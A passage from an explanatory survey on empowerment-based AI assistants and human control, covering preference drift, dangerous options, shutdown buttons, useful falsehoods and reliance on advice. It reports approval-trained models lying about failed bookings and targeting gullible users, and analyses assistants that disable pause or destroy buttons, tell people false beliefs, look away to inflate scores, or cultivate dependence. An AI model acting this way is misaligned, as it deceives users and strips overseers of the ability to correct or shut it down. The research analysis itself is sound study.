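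Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. Their agent calculates its reward as if the person will still be on the path whatever it does. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent treats the path as clear and takes the short way.

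In general, the AI computes its score with the delicate part fixed at the values it would have had under some default action. In the instrument example, the AI would use the same forecast, 80 percent for the violin, in every calculation. Talking the person into the ukulele would leave the score at −2.10 bits, while finding a better teacher would still raise it to −1.15. The same method would help the farmer. An assistant that has to plan as if his attachment to the farm will stay the same expects him to refuse to move, whatever it says about the farm.

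This avoids some of the objections to Harms's factor. The assistant gets no reward for making the person forget a philosophy lesson and no penalty if the lesson changes their mind. It can also build a fortress on request without a penalty. But it has no incentive of its own to defend the person's values, because it gets no credit for the results of preserving them.

Removing the incentive does not prevent accidental changes. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. Preferences may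 not be stable. The articles a user finds most interesting could also be the ones that radicalize them, and a system designed only to interest the user would still choose those articles.

The agent by the river illustrates another weakness. It will not push anyone in, but once someone is in the water, it takes the shorter route. An assistant built this way would not try to make a person give up the violin. But if they lost interest as a side effect of something else it did, it would accept their new goal and plan around it.

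The method requires designers to estimate how the person's preferences would have developed under the default action. They cannot learn this from experiments when effects take more than one step, though they can learn it from a simulator if its assumptions are right. They must also separate preferences from everything else. Music lessons, for example, change both what a person can play and what they want to play, and an assistant should get credit only for the change in what they can play.

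### What models learned from approval

The best evidence that training finds ways to exploit these incentives comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users, so the objective was approval rather than empowerment.

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all the scenarios. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful ways to please people. When a booking failed, the model told the user that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about one. When users wanted support for taking drugs or stealing, it encouraged them. Larger models from another family also learned harmful behaviour.

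In most of these cases, the model exploits wishes that people already have. The case closest to changing what someone wants involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario was unrealistic, because users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience and then rated the model more highly.

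The model also learned whom to manipulate. In one version of the therapy scenario, only 2 percent of users would reward harmful advice, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

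Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it made the model look safer on the standard tests. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

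An assistant trained on empowerment would get no reward for a thumbs-up, so these results do not show that it would manipulate anyone. But a score based on a forecast of the person's goals has a similar weakness, because the assistant can influence those goals. Someone who no longer wants to go to New York is, by that score, easier to help. A test for such behaviour would need simulated people whose goals respond to what the assistant says, unlike those in the earlier empowerment experiments. It would also have to report results separately for the most easily influenced people, since an overall average could hide harm to 2 percent of people.

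## Dangerous options, irreversible options and power over others

An assistant that does not try to change what a person wants can still raise its score by giving that person dangerous options. Empowerment is measured by how many distinguishable outcomes a person can bring about, and a disaster is easy to distinguish from other outcomes. The ability to cause one therefore adds to the score, even if the disaster would harm someone else.

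### A lever that ends everything

In a deterministic world, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable histories. Suppose a person can bring about any of four harmless outcomes at each step. Over two steps they can produce 4 × 4 = 16 different histories, so their empowerment is 4 bits. The assistant then installs a lever that ends everything, so nothing more can happen once someone pulls it. Pulling it at the first step produces one history. After each of the four harmless first moves, the person can choose any of the four harmless outcomes or the lever, which adds 20 more histories. The total is now 21, so the lever has raised the person's empowerment to log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits.

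A longer horizon does not reverse this. Over T steps there are 4^T histories without the lever and (4^(T+1) − 1)/3 with it, so the lever adds 0.32 bits over one step, 0.39 over two and 0.42 over ten. Empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting, so adding an option can never lower it if the person is free to ignore that option. Under the way of acting that reaches the maximum, the person rarely pulls the lever early, when doing so would rule out the most histories. In the ten-step case, the chance of pulling it is one in 1.4 million at the first step and one in five at the last.

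Real people make mistakes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also point out that a deployed assistant would add up scores over the states it visits, which can change how policies rank. Suppose the assistant earns the person's one-step empowerment at each of ten steps. Without the lever, that is 2 bits a step. With it, the person has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, until the lever ends everything, and 0 afterwards. If they pull it by mistake with probability p at each step, the expected total is

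2.32 × (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)/p.

| Situation | Chance of a pull within ten steps | Expected total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No lever | 0% | 20.0 |
| Lever, no mistakes | 0% | 23.2 |
| Lever, 1% mistakes per step | 10% | 22.2 |
| Lever, 3% mistakes per step | 26% | 20.3 |
| Lever, 5% mistakes per step | 40% | 18.6 |

The assistant withholds the lever only if mistakes happen in more than about 3.4 percent of steps. Over 100 steps, the limit falls to about 0.3 percent per step, but the overall risk the assistant accepts barely changes. In both cases it installs the lever unless the person has more than roughly a one in four chance of ending everything.

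The limit also depends on the person's other options, and the assistant is most likely to give a dangerous option to people who have the fewest. For someone with 1,000 harmless outcomes at each step, the lever adds little and puts a lot at risk, so the assistant withholds it if mistakes happen in more than about 3 of every 100,000 steps. For someone with only one possible outcome, the lever raises empowerment from 0 bits to 1 bit, so the assistant would install it even if that person were certain to pull it at once.

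Pulling the lever lowers the score only because the person loses options. A button that causes an hour of agony but leaves the person's choices as they were adds a fifth outcome with no penalty. The total is 23.2 bits no matter how often they press it by accident.

Effective empowerment, which depends on how the person really behaves, gives the lever less value in this example. If the person otherwise chooses evenly among the four harmless outcomes, a lever they never pull adds nothing. Occasional accidental pulls add some information because their result is distinctive, but this outweighs the lost future only if accidents happen in fewer than about 0.13 percent of steps. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has a theorem linking effective empowerment to reward, but the theorem doesn't apply to such a lever because it assumes *ergodicity*. Ergodicity normally means that every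 state stays reachable from every other, but no other state can be reached once the lever is pulled.

### Asking for confirmation

Attainment-based power includes a model of human error, so an assistant that maximizes it has a reason to guard against mistakes. Heitzig and Potham study a person who wants the assistant to do one of two tasks and who gives the wrong order with probability ε each time. The assistant commits in advance to acting only after receiving the same order k times in a row. If the orders disagree, the person starts again.

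A round of k orders succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, ends in the wrong task with probability ε^k, and otherwise leads to another round, with probability q. With the person's discount factor γₕ, their capability for each task is

C = γₕ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γₕ^k q).

The table uses an error rate of 10 percent and γₕ = 0.99.

| Orders required | Capability | Chance of the wrong task |
|---|---|---|
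| 1 | 0.891 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.02% |

The assistant asks for one confirmation of the original order, making two orders in total. A third order would prevent nearly all of the remaining mistakes, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit. The 2025 paper recommended three orders for the same error rate because its formula left out the delay in the final, successful round. An assistant that maximized standard empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation, since that measure doesn't account for mistakes.

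This calculation leaves out how bad a mistake would be. The assistant asks for two orders whether the person is choosing a drink or an operation. If people err only 1 percent of the time, it acts on the first order, even if the action is irreversible. This is partly because the proof covers an assistant that gives no weight to the person's later power. The 2025 paper predicts that one that does would ask more often, because delaying an irreversible action preserves the person's choice for longer.

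### Withholding the means of harm

Heitzig and Potham examine a dangerous option directly in their 2025 paper, where an assistant can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. While awake, the person can reach the equivalent of x goals with certainty, and having the pill adds up to one more. In a coma they can attain only one, staying alive. If the person takes the pill with probability p at each step, the assistant provides it only when, approximately,

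p < ((1 − γᵣ)/γᵣ) · v/x².

Here γᵣ is the assistant's discount factor, and v (at most 1) measures how reliably the person could use the pill if they wanted to. The approximation holds for large x when the parameters that penalize inequality between people and between moments are both 1. With γᵣ = 0.99 and x = 100, p has to be below one in a million. An assistant that added up standard empowerment with the same discount would provide the pill if the probability were below about one in 46,000.

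This is an improvement, but it has the same bias against people with few options. With v = 1, the exact formula gives a limit of about one in 1,500 for someone with four goals and one in 300 for someone with two. For someone who can attain only one goal, there is no limit, because a coma would not reduce their measured power. Heitzig and Potham assume that x is greater than 1, which excludes this case.

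The variable p is also the chance that the person uses the pill for any reason, so a decision they have thought about for years counts against giving them the pill as much as an accident would. The assistant therefore respects people's choices less when those choices would leave them with fewer options.

Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to be even more reluctant to provide the means of harming others, because it is averse to inequality. They offer no formal analysis, and a small example does not support this. Suppose two neighbours can attain four goals each, and a device would give one of them a fifth goal and the power to reduce the other to one goal. With the same settings, the limit is one in 1,500, the same as for the pill. The limit is stricter if the device threatens many people, but looser, about one in 1,000, if the potential victim has only two goals to begin with and so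 has less to lose. Under plain empowerment of a single user, there is no limit, because harm to a neighbour does not affect the user's score.

An assistant can also end up with dangerous options itself. The 2025 paper gives the example of an assistant that opens boxes of switches and keeps those that only it can read. Some of these switches might destroy the world. The assistant could flip one of them because it maximizes only softly, meaning that it sometimes takes an action it does not rate highest. If the share of such switches grows from box to box, the assistant eventually does better to leave the next box closed. An assistant that maximizes more softly reaches that point earlier, but is also more likely to open the box anyway. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the assistant plan as if it were more prone to mistakes than it is.

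### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether their assistant would let a person stop it. In their model, the assistant can enable or disable two buttons: a pause button, whose effect the person can undo later, and a destroy button, whose effect is permanent. Each working button adds one bit to the person's power, because they can choose whether to press it. But the person loses the assistant's help while it is paused or destroyed. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant will usually keep the pause button enabled and disable the destroy button. In their numerical example, it keeps the pause button enabled if the person presses it less than about one time in eleven.

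The proof in the 2026 paper mixes two units, however. It states the person's power in bits but then applies a formula meant for the number of goals. If we use bits throughout and set the parameters ξ, η and ρ to 1, the assistant keeps the pause button when

p < 1/(γᵣ(2^d − 1)),

where p is the chance at each step that the person pauses it and d is the number of bits its help is worth. A similar calculation gives a limit for the destroy button. The table assumes γᵣ = 0.99 and, in the last column, that the person never pauses the assistant.

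| Value of the assistant's help | Keeps the pause button if use is below | Keeps the destroy button if use is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | No limit | 0.5% per step |
| 1 bit | No limit | 0.17% |
| 3 bits | 14% | 0.03% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% | 0.008% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

The conclusion about the two buttons still holds, but as the assistant becomes more useful, the rate of button use it tolerates falls quickly. If its help is worth 10 bits, which means a thousand times as many goals, it disables even the pause button for a person who would use it more than once in a thousand steps. In the top row, the assistant is no help at all, yet it still disables the destroy button if the person would press it in more than 0.5 percent of steps, because destroying the assistant would take away the person's two bits of control over it.

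One can defend this behaviour as a safeguard. Destruction is permanent, people press buttons by accident or in anger, and someone who relies on an assistant to breathe or to speak could lose nearly everything. A working pause button would still let them stop it in the meantime. Heitzig and Potham list self-preservation among the incentives of such an assistant and acknowledge that it might sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the assistant would refuse only when refusing increases human power as they measure it.

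That defence relies on the measurement being right, and people most need a destroy button when the measurement is wrong. An assistant that overestimates its usefulness has more reason to disable both buttons. The model also treats the value of the assistant's help, d, as independent of the chance of a pause, although people often press such buttons because the help has turned out to be harmful. Frequent pausing should therefore lower the assistant's estimate of d, but in the model it only gives the assistant a reason to disable the pause button.

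This fails the standard of corrigibility that Harms proposes, because the principal's power to correct the AI should not depend on the AI's opinion of its own value. Whether that standard is right depends partly on how much one trusts the assistant's model of the world. If the model were reliable, disabling the destroy button could prevent some tragic accidents. But for a new and powerful system whose model nobody can fully check, an assistant that nobody can permanently shut down seems a greater risk than those accidents.

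Designers can keep the destroy button out of the assistant's reach, but the assistant would still have a reason to get around that restriction. Heitzig and Potham suggest changing the objective so that the assistant plans as though it might become corrupted and start minimizing human power. They propose this as protection against system failure and don't apply it to the buttons. The change should make a destroy button more valuable, since the person could use it against the corrupted assistant. The increase would depend on the chance of corruption, which the designers would have to choose.

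### Bystanders

In the previous examples, a person misuses an option, but a third party can also lose power when the person does nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues tested this in the grid worlds described earlier, where a user and a bystander each walk towards their own goal. Whoever reaches their goal earns a point, and a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random.

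They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
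| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are large. Goal inference did worst when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment estimate assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the empowerment assistant had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them. This result favours empowerment, but it may depend on how the researchers estimated it.

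The bystanders lost power in several ways. One assistant could push boxes but not pull them back, and ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. In a layout where a box shut the bystander in a corner from the start, the assistant left the box there because freeing the bystander never helped the user.

The last case counts as a loss only because the assistant is compared with a random one, which would sometimes move the box by accident. The bystander loses nothing compared with the null policy, in which the assistant does nothing. Neither comparison shows whether the assistant had an obligation to help the bystander.

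The paper's frequencies include any fall in empowerment, however small, so random variation alone could produce a fall in many layouts. The 96 percent figure is therefore stronger evidence than the figures near one half. The program that generated the layouts also put some boxes next to the user and kept the rest off the bystander's path, which gave the user more to gain and the bystander more to lose. The results show that the problem can occur without any intent to harm, but not how common it would be in homes or offices.

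### Adding the bystander to the objective

Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. Maximizing the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

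If the user and a bystander compete for the same space, the user will inevitably lose something. This doesn't necessarily make the assistant worse, since the user's earlier success came partly from leaving someone else worse off. But the repair requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowded street. It also gives both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize.

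Adding up bits also permits very unequal results. The assistant can cut one person's options from two to one, leaving them no choice, and make up for it by raising someone else's from 1,000 to 2,000, since each change is worth one bit. Heitzig and Potham's formula rules out that trade. For smaller losses, it requires more compensation than a plain sum does. If the assistant takes one option from a person who has many, then with ξ = 1 it must give at least five to someone who already has twice as many, while a plain sum would require only three.

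### Value judgements in the repairs

One objection to these repairs is that they bring back the value judgements that empowerment was supposed to avoid. Heitzig and Potham concede part of this by calling the parameters of their objective normative, and they admit that some of their axioms about inequality may seem extreme. They justify these axioms by appeal to minimal individual rights, the idea that each person should have some choices that nobody may trade away. People who accept that idea can still disagree about how strong the protection should be.

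The choice of parameters greatly affects what the assistant does. In the pill example, the assistant would give the pill to a person with 100 goals only if the chance that they would take it was below about one in a million. If the designer raises ξ or η from 1 to 2, which penalizes periods of low power more heavily, the limit falls to about one in 50 million. Heitzig and Potham also chose to prefer reducing uncertainty, which their axioms do not require. The designer has to choose how much risk a person should be allowed to take, because facts about information channels do not determine it.

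A preference for reversible actions would count against the lever even if the person never made mistakes, but it would also count against surgery, having a child or publishing a book. The preference looks more neutral, but a designer who wants to exempt these has to decide which permanent changes are acceptable. Heitzig and Potham describe a milder rule that permits an action only if it is not expected to reduce long-term human power below its present level. Under this rule, an assistant could help with an irreversible project that leaves people with as much power as before. It still could not help someone give up power, for example by handing a family business to their children, unless the gains to others made up for the loss.

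Reversibility is also hard to measure in a way that protects people's control. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can remain reachable only because somebody else brings it about. If an assistant takes over a building's doors and opens them on its own schedule, people can still get into every room, so a measure of reachable states shows no loss. Their empowerment falls, however, because their own actions no longer affect which doors open.

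The objection does not defeat the whole approach. Deciding how much inequality or risk to allow is different from deciding what a particular person wants, and a designer can do it once, in public, without monitoring anyone's behaviour. Governments make similar choices when they regulate medicines or firearms. People can also debate a few openly chosen parameters more easily than thousands of preferences that an assistant has learned from data.

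Suffering is the harder part of the objection. All the repairs above depend only on how much power people have, so pain matters to the result only when it reduces what someone can do. If two buttons leave everyone with the same power, but one is harmless and the other causes agony, no choice of ξ, η or ρ would make the assistant prefer the harmless one. To rule out the harmful button, a designer would have to tell the assistant that pain is bad.

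## What people believe they control and what they do control

An assistant can mislead a person about what they are able to do, even if it doesn't change their goals or offer them anything dangerous. Whether this raises the assistant's score depends on whether the objective measures what the person could do, what they know how to do, or what they feel they can do.

Suppose a house has a panel of eight buttons, each for a different lighting scene. If all eight work, the panel gives 3 bits of *actual control*. A resident who knows what just two of the buttons do can reliably choose between two scenes, so their *usable control* is 1 bit. *Perceived control* is what the resident thinks they have. If six of the buttons don't work but the assistant says they all do, the resident may believe they can choose among eight scenes when only two are available.

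| The panel and the resident | Actual control | Usable control | Perceived control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight work, resident knows two | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All eight work, resident knows all | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Two work, resident knows which | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two work, resident believes all eight do | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits |

Standard empowerment depends only on actual control, so a working button counts in full even if nobody knows about it. An assistant that maximizes empowerment has a reason to reconnect the six dead buttons, because that adds 2 bits, but no reason to label them.

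Attainment-based power includes a model of the person, so it rewards teaching. Suppose the eight scenes are the goals, ζ is 2, and all the buttons work. A resident who wants an unfamiliar scene has to guess among six unfamiliar buttons, which gives a score of

log₂(2 + 6 × (1/6)²) = 1.12 bits.

Explaining the other six buttons raises it to 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to teach people useful skills and give them useful information, though they describe this as an intuition. Effective empowerment also rewards teaching, but only if the resident then uses the new buttons. It can also slightly reward the lie that all eight buttons work, if "nothing happens" counts as an outcome. A resident who chooses evenly between the two live buttons has 1 bit of effective empowerment, while one who believes all eight work and presses them equally often has 1.06 bits.

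User ratings reflect how much control people think they have. A resident who rates the assistant before trying the dead buttons will like a false label as much as a true one, and printing a label is easier than repairing the wiring. The model that told users their failed bookings had succeeded had likewise learned to get good ratings through false reports.

### Useful falsehoods

A measure that includes a model of the person rewards any belief that helps people succeed, even a false one. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. They expect this in coordination problems and social dilemmas, where people can all respond sensibly to one another and still end up worse off than necessary. They offer no formal analysis, but a small example shows how it could happen.

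Two neighbours could build a footbridge. If both work on it, each can then reach eight places, or 3 bits. If neither does, each can reach four, or 2 bits. Someone who works alone wastes the season and can reach only one, or 0 bits. If each neighbour wants as many bits as possible on average, working is the better choice only if the other is more than two thirds likely to join in. Each thinks the chance is one half, so neither works and the bridge isn't built. An assistant could tell each of them that the other has already agreed. Both would then work, and with ξ = 1 their aggregate power P would rise from 1 to 2.

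The neighbours' false belief comes true because they act on it, but other useful beliefs stay false. People who fish in the same lake might leave enough fish for next year because each thinks the others would report anyone who took too many, although nobody would. The assistant then has a reason to keep anyone from finding out that overfishing would go unreported.

Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the divergence between what people believe about each other's behaviour and the assistant's own model of that behaviour. They hope this would discourage such lies and encourage the assistant to share its model. It should work at the lake. If each person thinks a report is 90 percent likely and the probability in the assistant's model is 10 percent, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 2.5 bits, so even a modest weight would give the lie a large penalty.

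The penalty may not work for the bridge. Once each neighbour expects the other to turn up, both do, so their expectations will match a good model of their behaviour. The assistant lied about an agreement, but the penalty depends on whether people's predictions are right, and these are. The penalty also compares beliefs with the assistant's model, which may be wrong. Where it is, the assistant gains by persuading people to share its mistake. The penalty covers only beliefs about other people, so it would not apply to the false labels on the panel.

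### Looking away

An assistant may also raise its score by restricting its own observations, as *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns. Suppose one button on the panel lights up each evening and the resident always presses it. An assistant that can see the lights can predict every press, so the resident's effective empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant turns its camera away from the lights but can still see the buttons and the room, the presses look like free choices among eight scenes. The estimate rises to 3 bits, although the resident has gained nothing. A designer can prevent this by fixing what the assistant observes, but then has to decide in advance which facts about the resident's surroundings matter.

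### Reliance on advice

People can gradually lose control by not using it, even when nothing is mislabeled. This can happen with an AI that only gives advice, which a person can always ignore. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later cannot find the way alone. The driver's goals have not changed, and they never felt a loss.

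Oberman treats reliance as a state of the world that the adviser's messages can raise. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message,

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η measures how much the message builds reliance. A plain answer has an η of zero, and a flattering or engaging message has a higher one. The factor 1 − ε is the remaining independence, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades.

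The person's power is what they can guarantee no matter what the adviser recommends. In the simplest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task they value and an easy alternative. They would always choose the hard task if left alone, but the adviser can recommend the easy one. If they follow advice in a share ε of rounds, they can guarantee the hard task in only a share 1 − ε.

This adviser earns approval, and nothing in its reward depends on the person's power. Its reward each round is q + αε, where q is approval for the message itself. The second term is there because people who already rely on the adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer more highly. A message that cultivates reliance is slightly less useful and costs c in approval, but it raises approval in every later round. If reliance does not fade and the relationship has no end, cultivation pays when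 the adviser's discount factor γ is above

c/(αη + c).

With Oberman's values of α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.909. An adviser with γ = 0.95 is patient enough, but only if the relationship lasts. If someone resets reliance to zero after every τ rounds, a cultivating message in the first round brings in later approval worth

0.01 × (γ + γ² + … + γ^(τ−1)).

The total is 0.097 in a fifteen-round session and 0.102 in a sixteen-round one. Sending the message carries a penalty of 0.1, so the best policy cultivates reliance in sixteen-round sessions but not in fifteen-round ones.

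Crossing this threshold makes little difference at first. In a session of sixteen rounds, only the opening message is worth sending, and reliance reaches just 1 percent. The results below apply the same formulas to longer sessions.

| Rounds before a reset | Cultivating messages | Reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

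Without a reset, an adviser with γ = 0.99 would continue until reliance reached 90 percent. Two advisers with the same reward can behave quite differently if one has a longer memory or gives more weight to the future, and a safety test made of short conversations would not detect the difference.

### What a cap or a reset restores

One safeguard is to check before launch that no message can change a person's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance, meaning the share of their behaviour that follows the assistant's advice. Every message passes this check, even as reliance grows, because advice can only affect the behaviour that follows it.

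An outside cap on ε limits the loss. In the example with two tasks, a cap of 10 percent means the person can still guarantee the valued task in at least 90 percent of rounds. Oberman's general guarantee is much weaker, because one bad step can spoil everything that follows. It limits the total discounted loss to cap/(1 − γ)², but the loss can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) even without a cap. With γ = 0.95, a cap of 5 percent or more therefore guarantees nothing. Under a cap, the adviser also still has a reason to cultivate reliance up to the limit.

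A cap also doesn't undo the effects of earlier advice. Oberman describes a world with a good state and a bad state, where nobody can leave the bad one. If the adviser always pushes towards the bad state and the person follows the advice only 2 percent of the time, they have an 87 percent chance of being stuck there after 100 rounds.

Resetting the adviser's memory every fifteen rounds removes the incentive to cultivate reliance in the example. But it does not limit how far reliance can rise within a session if the adviser cultivates it anyway. A more persuasive adviser, whose messages each remove a fifth of the person's remaining independence, can raise reliance from zero to 96 percent in fourteen messages. The reset also does not undo past damage or restore skills the person has lost through disuse.

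When the advice is good, a cap limits helpful influence and a reset makes people explain themselves again. Oberman nevertheless counts reliance as a loss of power even when the adviser is kind. If the adviser always recommends the valued task, the person does it every round, but their guarantee is still only 1 − ε because they could not resist if the recommendations changed. This follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even without doing so.

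The model probably overstates the loss for people who pay attention. It assumes that a person follows terrible advice as readily as good advice, whereas a real driver would become suspicious after being sent into a few dead ends. It also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who takes a suggested detour as a sign of traffic and picks a different road. Oberman notes that such a person has at least as much power as the one in the model. Whether their power falls steadily as ε rises is an open question.

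An assistant that maximized empowerment would have different incentives, depending on the measure. Standard empowerment does not change when a person relies on advice, because they can still ignore it. Effective empowerment falls when advice makes a person's actions predictable, but only if the assistant counts its own messages as part of the state. Attainment-based power can rise with reliance, since people who follow good advice reach more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the assistant plan as though it might become corrupted. This would discourage dependence, because people who could manage without the assistant would then score higher.

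### The feeling of control

Psychologists use the term *sense of agency* for the experience of controlling events through one's own actions. This experience does not always match the control people actually have. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) mentions gamblers who bet more when they place the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. It also describes an earlier experiment in which a high level of computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency even when it helped them reach their goals. An assistant that increases what people can do may therefore leave them feeling less in control.

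Didion and colleagues studied what people feel when a computer carries out their instructions. They mainly measured *intentional binding*, the tendency to judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. In the first experiment, 35 people pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In half the rounds the voice repeated the direction the participant had chosen, and in the other half the computer picked one at random.

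The participants underestimated the time between the key press and the beep, but overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. With four directions to choose from, they had 2 bits of control over the movement when the computer obeyed them and none when it did not, but intentional binding, as measured by their time estimates, did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

In the second experiment, 47 people moved a character left or right to collect points. Binding occurred for the computer's spoken reply but not for the character's movement, and again it did not depend on whether the participant had chosen the direction. Didion and colleagues also asked how much people felt they had caused the movement. Most said they were in control when they had chosen the direction, and most said they were not when the computer had chosen it. These answers matched the participants'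 actual control, but nobody had tried to mislead them, so the experiment cannot show what they would have answered if the computer had ignored their choice while claiming to follow it.

When participants could choose, they moved towards the points in 99 percent of rounds. Anyone who could see the screen could predict nearly every press, so the participants' effective empowerment was less than 0.07 bits, even though they could freely choose between two directions and mostly felt in control.

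Researchers disagree about whether intentional binding measures agency. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), about the techniques magicians use to steer a spectator's choice, cites papers that dispute any link with intention, including one that attributes the effect to causation instead. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, mentions doubts that such indirect measures predict outcomes for users, and relies on a six-item questionnaire. Questionnaires are probably better for measuring perceived control, but they can't measure actual control. In a good card trick, the spectator sincerely reports a free choice when the magician has already determined the card.

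People can also hold on to their first impression of who is in control after control has changed. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 24 people interviewed virtual humans. Before each interview, an experimenter truthfully told the participant whether a person or a program controlled the virtual human. In half of the interviews, control switched after the second of five questions. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that participants changed their minds about the controller after the switch. This is only indirect evidence about how people judge their own control, because participants were judging who controlled a virtual human, and a button that does nothing is easier to notice than a change in conversational manner. But if an assistant gradually took over decisions, people might have little reason to revise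 their first impression.

### Disempowering conversations and user ratings

Laboratory tasks provide little evidence of how people use assistants in their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The study counts an interaction as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act in ways that do not fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for such harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

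Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 percent of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions that did not fit the person's values in 0.018 percent. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to mention it. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written, then wrote that "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended.

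In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. That would make sense if ratings reflect how people feel at the time, since someone who has just been told that their suspicions are correct, or has a finished message ready to send, may well feel more capable.

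The comparison does not prove that disempowerment caused the higher ratings. Few people rate their conversations, and those who come for emotional support may rate more generously than those who want help with code. The researchers also note that people may have a lasting wish to defer to others, in which case the ratings would reflect more than a passing mood.

The study does not measure actual control, and its definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities". A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values can count as empowered. Someone who asks an AI to write a public comment that misstates their position counts as disempowered, although they could still write one themselves. On the panel, the method might detect a resident who believed that six dead buttons worked, if the belief came up in conversation. It would not detect the loss of control if someone disconnected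 six buttons and told the resident.

### Testing the assistant's behaviour

Researchers can also test whether an assistant behaves in ways that ought to support people's control. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six such behaviours. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. The model under test answered each message once, and another language model scored the answer. The table gives the average scores.

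| What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Respect an unusual value that the user states | 42.1% |
| Correct a false statement the user has made | 39.6% |
| Leave major life decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Help a student think without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Decline to stand in for a partner or a professional | 33.0% |

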